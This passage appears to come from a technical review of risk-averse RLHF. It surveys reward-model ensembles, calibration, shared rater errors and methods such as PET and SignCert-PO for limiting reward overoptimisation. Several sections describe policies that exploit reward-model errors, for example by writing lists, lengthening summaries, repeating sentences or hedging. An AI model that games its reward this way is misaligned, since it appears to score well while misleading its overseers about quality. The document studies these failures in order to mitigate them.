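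Risk-averse training requires an estimate of the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Gleave and Irving first tested an ensemble's estimate through active learning, which uses the model's uncertainty to choose the comparisons that people label next. If the estimate is accurate, labelling the most uncertain comparisons should help the ensemble learn faster. At each step, the 417-million-parameter model selected one of 16 random comparisons and received its label, up to a total of 4,096 labels.

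The researchers tried labelling the comparison with the prediction closest to 50–50, the one on which the members disagreed most, and the one containing the summary that a randomly picked member scored highest. None of these methods did significantly better than choosing at random. A 50–50 prediction may mean that raters are split, so another label would add little information. Selecting by disagreement between members was supposed to avoid this problem, but it did not help either.

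The failure could have had other causes, such as comparisons that were all about equally informative, so Gleave and Irving ran a more direct test. They trained a reward model on all the human comparisons and used it as an oracle, an artificial rater whose probability of choosing each summary was known exactly. They then trained ensembles on a subset of the data, with labels drawn from the oracle's probabilities. For each test comparison, they measured the ensemble's error as the KL divergence between its prediction and the oracle's, and its epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the members' predictions.

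The rank correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. If the two rankings were related as in a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.36 would mean that the more uncertain of two comparisons had the larger error about 62 per cent of the time. Larger models helped modestly, and resampling the data made no significant difference.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Staying close to that model lets a reward model learn from relatively few comparisons, but it also limits how far the members can diverge. They suggested pretraining several language models separately, or using thousands of members. They also warned that summarisation is a narrow task compared with open-ended dialogue.

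The oracle made the test easier in one respect, because any mistake that the human raters shared could pass into the oracle and count as correct. The correlation of 0.36 therefore measures how well an ensemble detects errors caused by limited data, not errors in the human labels.

### Does separate training help?

Later evidence supports the suspicion about shared pretraining. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) studied models that predict the next piece of text. It divided a model's avoidable error into the part that pooling several models' predictions removes and the part that remains. Disagreement among the models reveals the first part.

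They then let models share the first part of their training before continuing separately on the same data in different orders. With $b/T$ for the shared fraction of training, the share of disagreement lost, compared with fully separate training, was roughly

$$0.857\,(b/T)^{0.445}$$

Sharing the first half of training removes about 63 per cent of the disagreement between models. Extrapolating to 90 per cent shared training gives a loss of about 82 per cent. LoRA adapters disagreed two to four times less than full networks that branched off at the same point. Penalising the models for being similar increased disagreement, but mostly by making each model worse.

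The formula may not carry over exactly to reward models, which learn a different task after pretraining. But it fits Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that reward models pretrained separately make better ensembles than those that differ only in later training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that disagreement reveals a growing share of the error as models get larger, though that share depends on an uncertain estimate of the unavoidable error.

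Comparing models from different families can also reveal mistakes that one model makes consistently. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks that required long answers. When a model gave much the same answer every time, disagreement with the other models was higher if that answer was wrong. The study compared answers rather than rewards, but the result gives a reason to build ensembles from different model families.

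### Calibration in larger reward models

Researchers have since measured calibration in much larger reward models. They usually report the expected calibration error, which they compute by grouping predictions by stated probability and averaging the gap between that probability and the share of predictions that are correct. Suppose a model is 80 per cent confident on 100 pairs and gets 72 right, then is 60 per cent confident on another 100 and gets 60 right. The gaps are 8 and 0 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 4 points.

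*RewardUQ*, a study from ETH Zurich, compared four methods of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, using language models with up to 32 billion parameters: an ensemble of small output networks, LoRA adapters, dropout and a Bayesian final layer. The models were trained on three datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench, a set of reply pairs in which the better reply is known. Calibration errors were mostly below 10 per cent.

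They also gave each reply a range of plausible rewards and called a choice confident if the two ranges did not overlap. If the scores are 2 and 0.5, the choice is confident with ranges of ±0.5 but not with ranges of ±1. Their main measure rewarded confident correct choices and penalised confident wrong ones. No method was consistently best. Starting from a network already trained on about 26 million preference pairs often mattered more than the choice of method. Gains shrank as models grew larger, which the researchers attributed to overconfidence.

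Training a model to predict a distribution can improve calibration. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a calibration error on RewardBench of 26.7 per cent for a baseline model with 32 billion parameters, and 10.6 and 5.2 per cent for two versions that predicted probabilities over grades. Accuracy also rose, from 70 per cent for the baseline to 81 and 91 per cent, so these two versions had fewer mistakes to be overconfident about.

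Large score differences can be a useful sign of reliability. *WildReward* (2026) reports a calibration error below 3 per cent on another benchmark after rescaling the differences with two fitted parameters. Accuracy rose to 87 per cent when it kept only the half of the predictions with the largest differences. *CAMEL* (2026) also found that accuracy increased with a model's confidence, but measured this on examples from the model's own training data.

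Language models that act as judges can learn calibration too. In *Judging with Confidence* (2025), models trained to match the distribution of human preferences were better calibrated than models simply asked to state their confidence. Reinforcement learning on 50,000 prompts with one label each worked better than imitation training on 5,000 prompts with ten labels each. Both used 50,000 labels, but the training methods also differed, so the result does not settle how best to spend a labelling budget.

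These figures are more encouraging than the correlation of 0.36, but they mostly describe a model's total confidence about pairs in a benchmark, whereas Gleave and Irving tested whether epistemic uncertainty ranked the errors correctly. The benchmark replies also did not come from a policy trained to score highly on these reward models. Overoptimisation produces unusual text, and good calibration on ordinary text is weak evidence that the model will be uncertain where it is wrong on unusual text.

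### Errors that leave no disagreement

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that some errors would remain hidden even if the measure of disagreement were perfect. In a simplified version of their model, which leaves out constants that do not affect the choice between replies, reward model $j$ gives a reply the score

$$r_j = q + c + u_j$$

where $q$ is the reply's true quality, $c$ is an error that all the models share and $u_j$ is the model's own error. Disagreement depends on how far each score lies from the average. Subtracting the average removes both $q$ and $c$ and leaves only differences between the $u_j$.

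Take the two replies about university credits, the confident but wrong A and the correct, more cautious B. Suppose that A has a true quality of 0 and B of 1.5, and that five reward models give these scores:

| | Scores | Mean | Variance | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A (wrong) | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 1.8 |
| Reply B (correct) | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

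The mean score is 0.5 higher for A than for B. Subtracting half the variance widens the gap to 0.74, and taking the minimum widens it to 1.3. Risk aversion increases the wrong choice's lead here because the models' scores for A share the same error, while their scores for B vary.

No further analysis of these scores can correct the mistake, because they would be the same if A had a true quality of 2 and the models shared no error. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, adding any amount to $q$ and subtracting it from $c$ leaves every score unchanged. To separate quality from shared error, a trainer needs information from outside the ensemble or an extra assumption about how the errors arise.

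Biased ratings cause reward models to share errors. If 70 per cent of raters prefer response A even though it gives false information, every model trained on their ratings learns the same preference. More ratings of the same kind make the models agree more closely without correcting the mistake. A calibration test will not detect it either, because a model that predicts the 70 per cent preference is perfectly calibrated to the raters.

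An outside check helps only if it does not share the reward model's bias. *CHARM* (2025) uses scores from Chatbot Arena, the voting website, to correct reward models that overrate the replies of particular language models. The corrected reward model also matched human preferences better for two language models left out of the correction. But Arena voters often prefer replies that endorse invalid claims, so their votes cannot reliably correct a reward model with the same preference. A fact-checker who knows the university's rules would be a better judge of reply A.

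### The effective size of an ensemble

Averaging reduces the models' separate errors but not the error they share. Suppose that each of $J$ models has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two models' errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The average error combines $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances, so its variance is

$$\frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

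The effective size $J_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of models with independent errors that would give an equally accurate average. Survey statisticians use the same formula when people in one neighbourhood give similar answers.

| Correlation of errors | Effective size of 5 models | Effective size of 100 models | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.78 | 4.81 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.47 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
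| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Adding 95 models to an ensemble of five with a correlation of 0.6 is equivalent to adding less than a fifth of an independent model. Reducing the correlation of the original five to 0.2 is equivalent to adding 1.3 independent models. The larger ensembles that Gleave and Irving suggested might give a steadier estimate of disagreement, but they would not reveal an error that all the members share.

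### How search exploits the remaining error

The variance describes the error on a typical reply, but best-of-n sampling looks for replies with unusually high scores. Afrin and Shihab derive a limit on how much the ensemble's average score overstates the quality of the chosen reply. For $K$ candidates, and again leaving out constants that are the same for every reply to a prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overstatement}] \le \sqrt{2v\log K}$$

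Here $v$ measures the spread of the average error, and equals $\sigma^2/J_{\text{eff}}$ if the errors are normally distributed. The limit grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. The expected quality loss compared with the best candidate is at most twice this limit.

With $\sigma$ = 1 and 16 candidates, the limit on the overstatement is 1.94 for five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, and 1.83 for a hundred such models. For five models with independent errors, it is 1.05. The limit rises slowly with more search, doubling when the number of candidates goes from 16 to 65,536.

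This is an upper limit, not a prediction. It assumes that the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, including on the replies that the search produces. The proof covers a search that learns from earlier scores only if the errors still meet this condition after each step. Afrin and Shihab state that it does not cover training in which the policy and its errors keep changing together, as can happen in RLHF.

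### Audits with real reward models

Simulations with normally distributed errors confirmed the mathematics under its own assumptions, with average results staying within the limits for all 120 combinations of settings. The overstatement reached at most 56 per cent of its limit and the loss of quality at most 12 per cent of its limit, so the formulas can greatly overestimate the damage.

Afrin and Shihab also tested panels drawn from three families of real reward models, and measured quality with a reward model outside the panels. Two small language models generated up to 32 replies to each of 200 test prompts. A panel of four reward models had an effective size of only about 1.5. Its scores overstated the quality of the chosen replies by 0.80 and 0.69 points on a standardised scale for the two language models, compared with 1.19 and 1.27 for a single reward model. The panel reduced the loss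 of quality by less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The single reward model was the same one throughout, so the comparison partly reflects which models were in the panel.

The effective size of 1.5 is also uncertain, because the outside model makes mistakes too. If it overrates a reply by one point, all four models in the panel seem to underrate that reply by one point, which looks like a shared error. If the outside model were as noisy as each panel model, four models with independent errors would have an apparent effective size of 1.6. If the outside model makes the same mistakes as the panel, comparing them does not reveal those mistakes.

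Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures can remove this distortion if their errors are independent of each other and of the panel's. For school maths problems, one measure can be whether the answer is correct. In a test on such problems, a weak language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and at least one answer was correct for about 37 per cent of the problems. Choosing the answer with the highest average score from five reward models gave a correct answer for 10 per cent of the problems, about 3 percentage points more than single models achieved on average. Using the minimum score or penalising disagreement gave 10.8 per cent, but the difference from averaging was too small to distinguish from chance.

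Open-ended prompts have no answer key. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside reward models from different families and found that the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Two trainers who checked the same ensemble against different outside models could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which replies it overrated.

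## What happened when risk-averse training was tried on language models?

In late 2023, two research teams tested whether ensembles of reward models could prevent overoptimisation in language models. Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious ways of combining the reward models' scores practically eliminated it. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced it but did not remove faults that several reward models shared. Researchers have since tried other forms of caution, and how much these seem to help depends heavily on what they are compared with.

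A cautious ensemble may beat a single reward model simply because combining several models cancels some of their errors. The cautious rule therefore also has to be compared with the mean of the same ensemble, which involves no risk aversion.

### A simulated rater with noisy labels

Like Gao and colleagues, Coste and colleagues replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model. Theirs had 7 billion parameters. A policy with 1.4 billion parameters wrote two replies to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. They ran the experiments once with these labels and once with a quarter of them reversed, to imitate disagreement among people. Each ensemble had five reward models, with 44 million parameters each in the main tests. All five learned from the same labels and differed only in the starting values of the last layer and the order of the training data.

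In the best-of-n tests, the ensemble chose from up to 12,500 replies to each prompt. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell when the team ranked replies by the ensemble's mean score, but not when they used the minimum or the mean minus half the variance. All three rules beat single reward models, improving the final gold score by up to about 75 per cent with noisy labels and 30 per cent without.

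A percentage of a reward score depends on where the score's zero is, so win rates are easier to interpret. With noisy labels, the reply chosen by the ensemble's minimum scored higher under the gold model than the one chosen by a single reward model 58.3 per cent of the time, compared with 57.8 per cent for the reply chosen by the ensemble's mean.

Caution made more difference in PPO, which can move the policy towards replies that the starting model would almost never write. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced but did not eliminate overoptimisation. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A policy trained on a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which held back its improvement considerably.

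The team also tracked how much the five models disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores rose to about 2.5 times its initial level when the policy trained on the mean, but to only about 1.2 times when it trained with a variance penalty. So the penalty kept the policy away from replies on which the models disagreed.

The results held when the team reversed 35 per cent of the labels and when they extended PPO from 3,000 to 10,000 steps. Ensembles of four did about as well as ensembles of five, but ensembles of three did noticeably worse. Picking the single most accurate reward model would not have been a reliable alternative, because in one set of five, the model with the largest error on held-out comparisons did not lead to overoptimisation, while some with smaller errors did.

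Some sample replies had faults that the gold score did not capture. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating sentences such as "It is a major hub for a variety of airlines". The policies trained with the minimum and the variance penalty avoided this repetition, but both gave the wrong location for the airport, which is about 14 miles south of the city centre. One put it 43 miles away and the other 70 miles east of the city. Policies this small may not have learned the distance, and training them to be cautious about the reward cannot correct that.

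### Human judgements and separately pretrained models

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on real human comparisons, including Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness judgements. To test whether reward models make more varied mistakes when they start from different pretrained models, they pretrained T5, an open language model from Google, five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). They then trained five reward models from each copy for each task, which gave them 25 reward models per task at each size.

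The 25 largest dialogue reward models were almost equally accurate on test comparisons, averaging 69.2 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two of them each picked the best of 16 replies, they chose the same one only 55 per cent of the time if they shared their pretraining, and 44 per cent if they did not. Reward models with similar test accuracy can therefore lead to different policies.

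The team built some ensembles from five reward models that shared their pretraining and others from five that were pretrained separately. They judged the results with a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons. In the dialogue task, they used the 3-billion-parameter reward models to pick the best of 32 replies and compared it with an ordinary reply from the starting model. Replies chosen by a single reward model won 77.9 per cent of the time. Using the mean score of five models with shared pretraining raised this to 80.5 per cent, and using the mean of five with separate pretraining raised it to 81.6 per cent. Using the minimum score of the separately pretrained models gave only 79.2 per cent.

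The benefit of separate pretraining was clearer in reinforcement learning. With single reward models, the larger model's score often fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. This happened less with ensembles whose members shared pretraining, and least with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately, where it happened only with the smallest reward models.

The larger reward model may have been too lenient, because it was trained on the same human comparisons as the models it was evaluating. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model that was not trained on those comparisons, to judge which replies were better. This evaluation also favoured the ensembles' results over those of single models, but it revealed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the replies worse.

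### The faults that remained

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at how replies changed during reinforcement learning. In the dialogue task, the share of replies written as lists rose to about 50 per cent, although only about 8 per cent of the replies in the human comparisons were lists. In the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length and copied much more from the original post.

These two faults seem to have different causes. Raters had slightly preferred longer summaries, and training exaggerated that preference. Lists, however, were about as common in the replies that raters rejected as in those they preferred. The reward models apparently learned to score lists higher even though raters had not favoured them, perhaps because lists resembled something else that raters liked.

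A third task rewarded summaries of news articles only for being consistent with the article. All the policies learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Ensembles helped little because these summaries scored well with every reward model. A chat model could similarly answer the question about returning to university by saying that the decision is personal and depends on many factors.

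The team explains that ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases, but reinforcement learning can lead the policy to replies far from the training data, where all the members make the same mistake and so agree.

However, the experiment with lists is weaker evidence against risk aversion than the growth in summary length, which occurred with every member of the ensemble. The ensemble in the list experiment used the mean of its five members' scores, and only three of those members, when used alone, led to policies that wrote lists about half the time. The other two may have scored lists lower, in which case using the minimum would have given their scores more weight. Eisenstein and colleagues do not report how often a policy trained on the minimum wrote lists.

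### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the difference comes from the labels. Reversing a quarter of them does not consistently favour one kind of reply, so the resulting errors depend partly on how each reward model happens to fit the noise. Caution works well against such errors. People's choices also contain consistent tendencies, such as a preference for longer summaries, which every reward model can learn.

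The two teams also defined failure differently. Coste and colleagues counted a policy as failing when its gold score fell, so if the gold model overrated lists, a policy that wrote more of them would count as improving. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the policies' replies with those in the human data, so they could notice an odd change in style even when every reward model scored it highly.

Coste and colleagues measured quality at successive points of a training run, while Eisenstein and colleagues ran a separate, long training run for each strength of the KL penalty. Eisenstein's group argues that a policy measured partway through a run may not yet have found the highest-scoring replies available at that distance from the starting model.

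### What caution adds to the mean

The table shows win rates from both studies. The simulated-label results come from Coste and colleagues' noisy condition and compare each ensemble with a single reward model, so 50 means no difference. The human-label results come from Eisenstein and colleagues' separately pretrained ensembles and measure how often the chosen reply beat one from the starting model. The penalty is half the variance in the simulated-label tests and the standard deviation in the human-label tests.

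| Labels and method | Size of reward models | One model | Mean of five | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, best of 12,500 | 7 million | 50 | 57.7 | 61.3 |
| Simulated, best of 12,500 | 44 million | 50 | 57.8 | 58.2 |
| Simulated, best of 12,500 | 1.3 billion | 50 | 72.3 | 73.8 |
| Simulated, PPO | 7 million | 50 | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| Simulated, PPO | 1.3 billion | 50 | 56.2 | 63.1 |
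| Human, best of 64 summaries | 220 million | 68.5 | 72.1 | 73.1 |
| Human, best of 64 summaries | 3 billion | 85.3 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| Human, best of 32 dialogue replies | 3 billion | 77.9 | 81.6 | 79.7 |

In best-of-n, most of the gain comes from averaging the reward models. The penalty adds at most 3.6 points, and it slightly worsens results with the largest reward models trained on human labels. In PPO with simulated labels, averaging the smallest models hardly improves on a single model, while the penalty adds 8.2 points. With the larger models, averaging and the penalty contribute about equally.

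The advantage of caution in PPO did not clearly appear in human labels. The next table shows results from Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue task with their smallest reward models, scored by the larger reward model.

| Reward used in training | KL coefficient 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | −0.35 | 1.03 | 1.43 |
| Shared pretraining, mean | 0.04 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Shared pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 0.24 | 1.59 | 1.43 |
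| Separate pretraining, mean | 1.22 | 1.75 | 1.51 |
| Separate pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 0.64 | 1.70 | 1.34 |

For models with shared pretraining, the penalty helps a little when the KL coefficient is low. For separately pretrained models, it makes the result worse at all three coefficients. Pretraining the models separately matters much more than the choice of rule. At a coefficient of 0.025, it raises the score of the mean rule from 0.04 to 1.22. It also takes far more compute, because the trainer has to pretrain five language models instead of fine-tuning one model five times.

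With 3-billion-parameter reward models and a KL coefficient of 0.01, a single model scored 2.25, while the separately pretrained ensemble scored 2.65 with the mean and 2.69 with the risk-averse penalty. Using an ensemble helped, but the penalty added very little.

Together, the two studies suggest that risk-averse training helps most when the reward models are weak, their errors are largely random and reinforcement learning optimises strongly against them. With better reward models and human labels, using the mean reward (the expected-value rule) worked about as well.

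### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

Instead of combining several reward models, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a single one to give lower scores to replies that the data did not support. They call the method PET. It starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats these steps:

1. The starting policy writes 64 replies to a prompt, and the current reward model picks the one it scores highest.
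2. Training lowers that reply's score relative to the score of an ordinary reply from a reference policy.
3. At the same time, training keeps the reward model's predictions close to the human comparisons.

In symbols, PET looks for the reward function $r$ that minimises

$$V_r(\pi_{r}) - V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + c\,L(r)$$

where $V_r$ is the average score of a policy under $r$, $\pi_r$ is the policy that picks the best of 64 replies according to $r$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, $L(r)$ is the error in predicting the comparisons and $c$ is a weight. Adding a constant to every score changes both averages equally, so the method does not depend on where the zero lies.

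Suppose the reward model gives a very high score to advice to resign today, but few comparisons contain such advice. PET can lower that score with little effect on the prediction error. If people had preferred this advice in thousands of comparisons, lowering its score would make many predictions worse, so the score would stay high. PET therefore mainly penalises high scores that have little support in the data, and it does this without measuring disagreement between models.

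The team tested PET by training a model with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. A larger language model judged how often the summaries were better than human-written ones. Picking the best of 64 summaries gave a win rate of 39.2 per cent with the pessimistic reward model and 32.0 per cent with the ordinary one. The results for PPO depended on the KL penalty:

| Reward model | PPO with KL penalty | PPO without KL penalty |
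|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

PET prevented a collapse when the policy was trained without a KL penalty. The policy still moved far from the starting model, to a KL distance of 114, compared with about 10 for the two policies trained with the penalty. So a policy can move a long way without its summaries getting worse, and the KL penalty may rule out good policies along with bad ones.

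But the best result with PET was only 0.6 points above ordinary PPO with its usual KL penalty. Combining PET with the KL penalty gave a worse result than using either alone, whereas in Coste and colleagues' experiments a cautious ensemble worked best with a small KL penalty. Xu and colleagues also prove that PET's best-of-n policy does about as well as any other best-of-n policy that the data cover well, but the proof does not extend to PPO, which they used for their main results.

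PET did better in a simpler test, where the policy had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Its continuations scored 98.3 for positive sentiment, compared with 91.8 for ordinary PPO and 95.0 for direct preference optimisation. The language model that judged the continuations had also produced the training labels, so the labels matched the experimenters' goal exactly, which they don't in open-ended conversation.

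### Reducing the influence of fragile scores

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) changed how the policy learns from the reward model's scores without changing the reward model itself. They used Dr.GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that draws several replies to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score. The difference is the reply's advantage, $A$. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative advantage less likely, so an advantage with the wrong sign moves the policy in the wrong direction.

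Their method, SignCert-PO, asks how much the reward model's last layer would have to change before the sign flipped. If $h_j$ is the list of features that the reward model computes for reply $j$, and $\bar h$ is the group's average, the smallest such change is

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}$$

A reply therefore has a fragile sign if its score is close to the average or its features are unusual. The method then replaces the advantage with

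$$\tilde A_j = \Big(1 - \frac{\epsilon}{\Delta_j}\Big) A_j$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose two replies to the university question both have an advantage of 0.6. One has typical features, at a distance of 0.5 from the group's average, and the other has unusual ones, at a distance of 3. Their values of $\Delta$ are 1.2 and 0.2. With $\epsilon$ = 0.3, the typical reply's advantage falls to 0.45 and the unusual reply's falls to −0.3. Training then makes the unusual reply less likely, even though the reward model scored it above average.

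For replies with below-average scores, the correction raises the score instead. An advantage of −0.6 at a distance of 0.5 becomes −0.45. This makes the method more like the Bayesian correction for the optimiser's curse than a penalty on uncertainty, but unlike the Bayesian correction, it can move a score past the average. The team tried settings that reversed the direction of training for 10 to 50 per cent of the replies.

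Ono and colleagues compared their method with training without any such correction, with an ensemble of three reward models that subtracted a multiple of their standard deviation, and with AdvPO. AdvPO (2024) estimates uncertainty from the reward model's last-layer features and its training data, then optimises the policy against a pessimistic reward. The table shows how often a gold model preferred each policy's reply to a reference reply at the end of training, using instructions from AlpacaFarm. Column headings give policy size in billions of parameters.

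| Method | Summaries, 1 | Summaries, 1.5 | Summaries, 2.8 | Summaries, 3 | Instructions, 1.5 | Instructions, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr.GRPO alone | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble with penalty | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

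The penalised ensemble did worse than Dr.GRPO alone in all four summary tests. It did better on instructions, but only about as well as the starting model, so training had achieved almost nothing by this measure.

The rule did poorly here after working well for Coste and colleagues, but the two tests differed in several ways. The ensemble had only three members, each smaller than the single reward model used by the other methods. The models' smaller size does not seem to explain the failure, because three full-sized models had a win rate of 5.9 per cent in the first summary test, compared with 6.1 per cent for the smaller ones. The researchers do not report results for the mean of the same ensemble, so it is unclear whether the penalty itself is at fault.

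Ono and colleagues' method had the highest win rate in five of the six tests. In the other, the second summary test, it did no better than Dr.GRPO alone, while a method that keeps the policy close to familiar replies reached 78.3 per cent. The researchers could not find public code for that method or for AdvPO, so they wrote their own versions, and the originals might perform differently.

SignCert-PO also needs only one reward model and adds almost no training time. But it measures how unusual a reply is within its group without using the reward model's training data, so it doesn't show whether the comparisons in that data covered similar replies. In a check on one reward model, replies with a larger $\Delta$ more often had the same sign under the gold model, which suggests that the measure is still informative.

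### How much survives a well-tuned comparison

The largest gains in these papers come from comparisons with training runs that had collapsed. In the first summary test, SignCert-PO finished at 60.0 per cent, 39 points ahead of Dr.GRPO alone at 21.0. But Dr.GRPO alone had reached 55.8 per cent at its best point during training, and stopping there would have left it only about four points behind. In a single run, repeatedly retraining the reward model to suit the policy's current replies also raised Dr.GRPO's final result to 57.6 per cent.

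The gains in the other studies also depend on the KL penalty. PET's advantage over ordinary PPO shrinks from 33.6 points to 0.6 when ordinary PPO has its KL penalty. In Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue task, averaging separately pretrained reward models scored 1.57 higher than using a single small reward model at a KL coefficient of 0.025, but the difference is only 0.32 when each method uses its best coefficient in the table.

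Choosing the right coefficient or stopping point requires a reliable measure of true quality. The researchers had a gold model or an outside judge to measure it, but a trainer may learn it only after collecting many human ratings. A method that works across a wide range of settings is therefore useful even if perfect tuning would make it unnecessary. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable penalty weights worked.

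But risk-averse training can also fail if its settings are unsuitable. Ono and colleagues found that SignCert-PO also collapsed when the KL coefficient was only 0.001. They chose each method's settings by its win rate on the evaluation prompts, as judged by the gold model, so the reported results are probably better than someone training a model without such a judge could expect.

### Artificial judges and single replies

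All four teams used models rather than people to judge the trained policies' replies. When Ono and colleagues had three models judge the same SignCert-PO policy, its win rate against human-written summaries was 43.7, 60.0 or 78.5 per cent, depending on the judge. The policy beat one trained with Dr.GRPO alone according to all three judges, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of the gain. Even the ranking could be wrong if the judges share a preference that people do not have.

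The policies were also small by current standards. In the largest test by Ono and colleagues, a policy with 6.9 billion parameters won 89.0 per cent of comparisons with SignCert-PO and 87.3 per cent without it, in one run of each. Larger models may benefit less from caution because their reward models are more accurate, but a win rate already close to 90 per cent also leaves little room for improvement.

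Most of the tasks involved summarising a text or following a single instruction. Only Eisenstein and colleagues used conversations, and their policy learned to write just one reply of at most 256 tokens (roughly 200 words) to an existing conversation. None of the experiments tested whether a cautious reply improves the rest of the conversation. A cautious answer to the user thinking of leaving a job might prompt them to explain their situation, or it might end the exchange.

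## What if the uncertainty is disagreement between people?

The arguments for caution so far assume that each reply has one true reward, which the trainer may have overestimated. But two reward models can also differ because the people whose ratings they learned from want different things, and then both scores can be right. If the trainer lowers the score of a disputed reply in that case, they are deciding to give extra weight to the wishes of the people who dislike it, not guarding against a mistake.

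### How pooled comparisons rank replies

Suppose 100 people ask whether to leave a job for university. Reply A weighs the pros and cons. Reply B does so more briefly and adds a paragraph on hardship grants. Eighty of them can pay for university themselves and slightly prefer A, but the other 20 could go only with a grant.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the 80 who don't need a grant | 2 | 1 |
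| Reward for the 20 who do | 0 | 6 |
| Average reward | 1.6 | 2.0 |

If everyone always picks the reply that is better for them, A wins 80 per cent of comparisons. If each person instead chooses probabilistically, following the Bradley-Terry model, A still wins 59 per cent. In both cases, a reward model trained on the pooled choices scores A higher even though B has the higher average, because each comparison counts equally no matter how much the person choosing has at stake.

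Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a similar case in which a chatbot for college applicants learns to leave out a grant for low-income students because most of its users are well off. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the alternatives.

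Borda count can rank a reply first even when most people prefer another one. In an example from their proof, 60 per cent of people value option X at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Ninety per cent value Y at 3 and the rest value it at 1, while everybody values Z at 2. X has the highest average value and beats each of the others by 60 to 40. But Y beats Z by 90 to 10, so Borda count ranks Y first because it wins 65 per cent of its comparisons and X wins 60 per cent.

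If the data did not contain Z, X would come first, so the ranking depends on which replies the trainer includes. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which raising a third reply's share of the data from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited comparisons.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda ranking still matches the ranking by average reward when people disagree, if their deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every reply, under a mild further condition. Disagreement caused by ordinary carelessness may roughly fit this description, but disagreement over the grants paragraph does not, because people differ far more about B than about A.

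Improving the fitting method cannot, in general, recover the average value of a reply from pooled choices. Suppose one reply is worth 0 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half of them and −1 to the other half, for an average of 1. The vote splits evenly. It would still split evenly if the second reply were worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, but the average would then be −1.

People choose less consistently when they care less, so the randomness in their choices reveals a little about how strongly they feel. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this helps when utilities lie between 0 and 1 and each person makes one comparison. If $\beta$ measures how decisively people choose (unrelated to the KL coefficient), every method has a worst case in which the best policy's average utility is about $\beta/2$ times its own. With $\beta$ =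 5, the method gets about 40 per cent of the achievable average. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other policy would beat in a head-to-head vote, and its worst case matches this bound. RLHF can do far worse when the KL distance is limited. These worst-case results don't indicate how much an ordinary chat model loses.

### A low quantile as a veto

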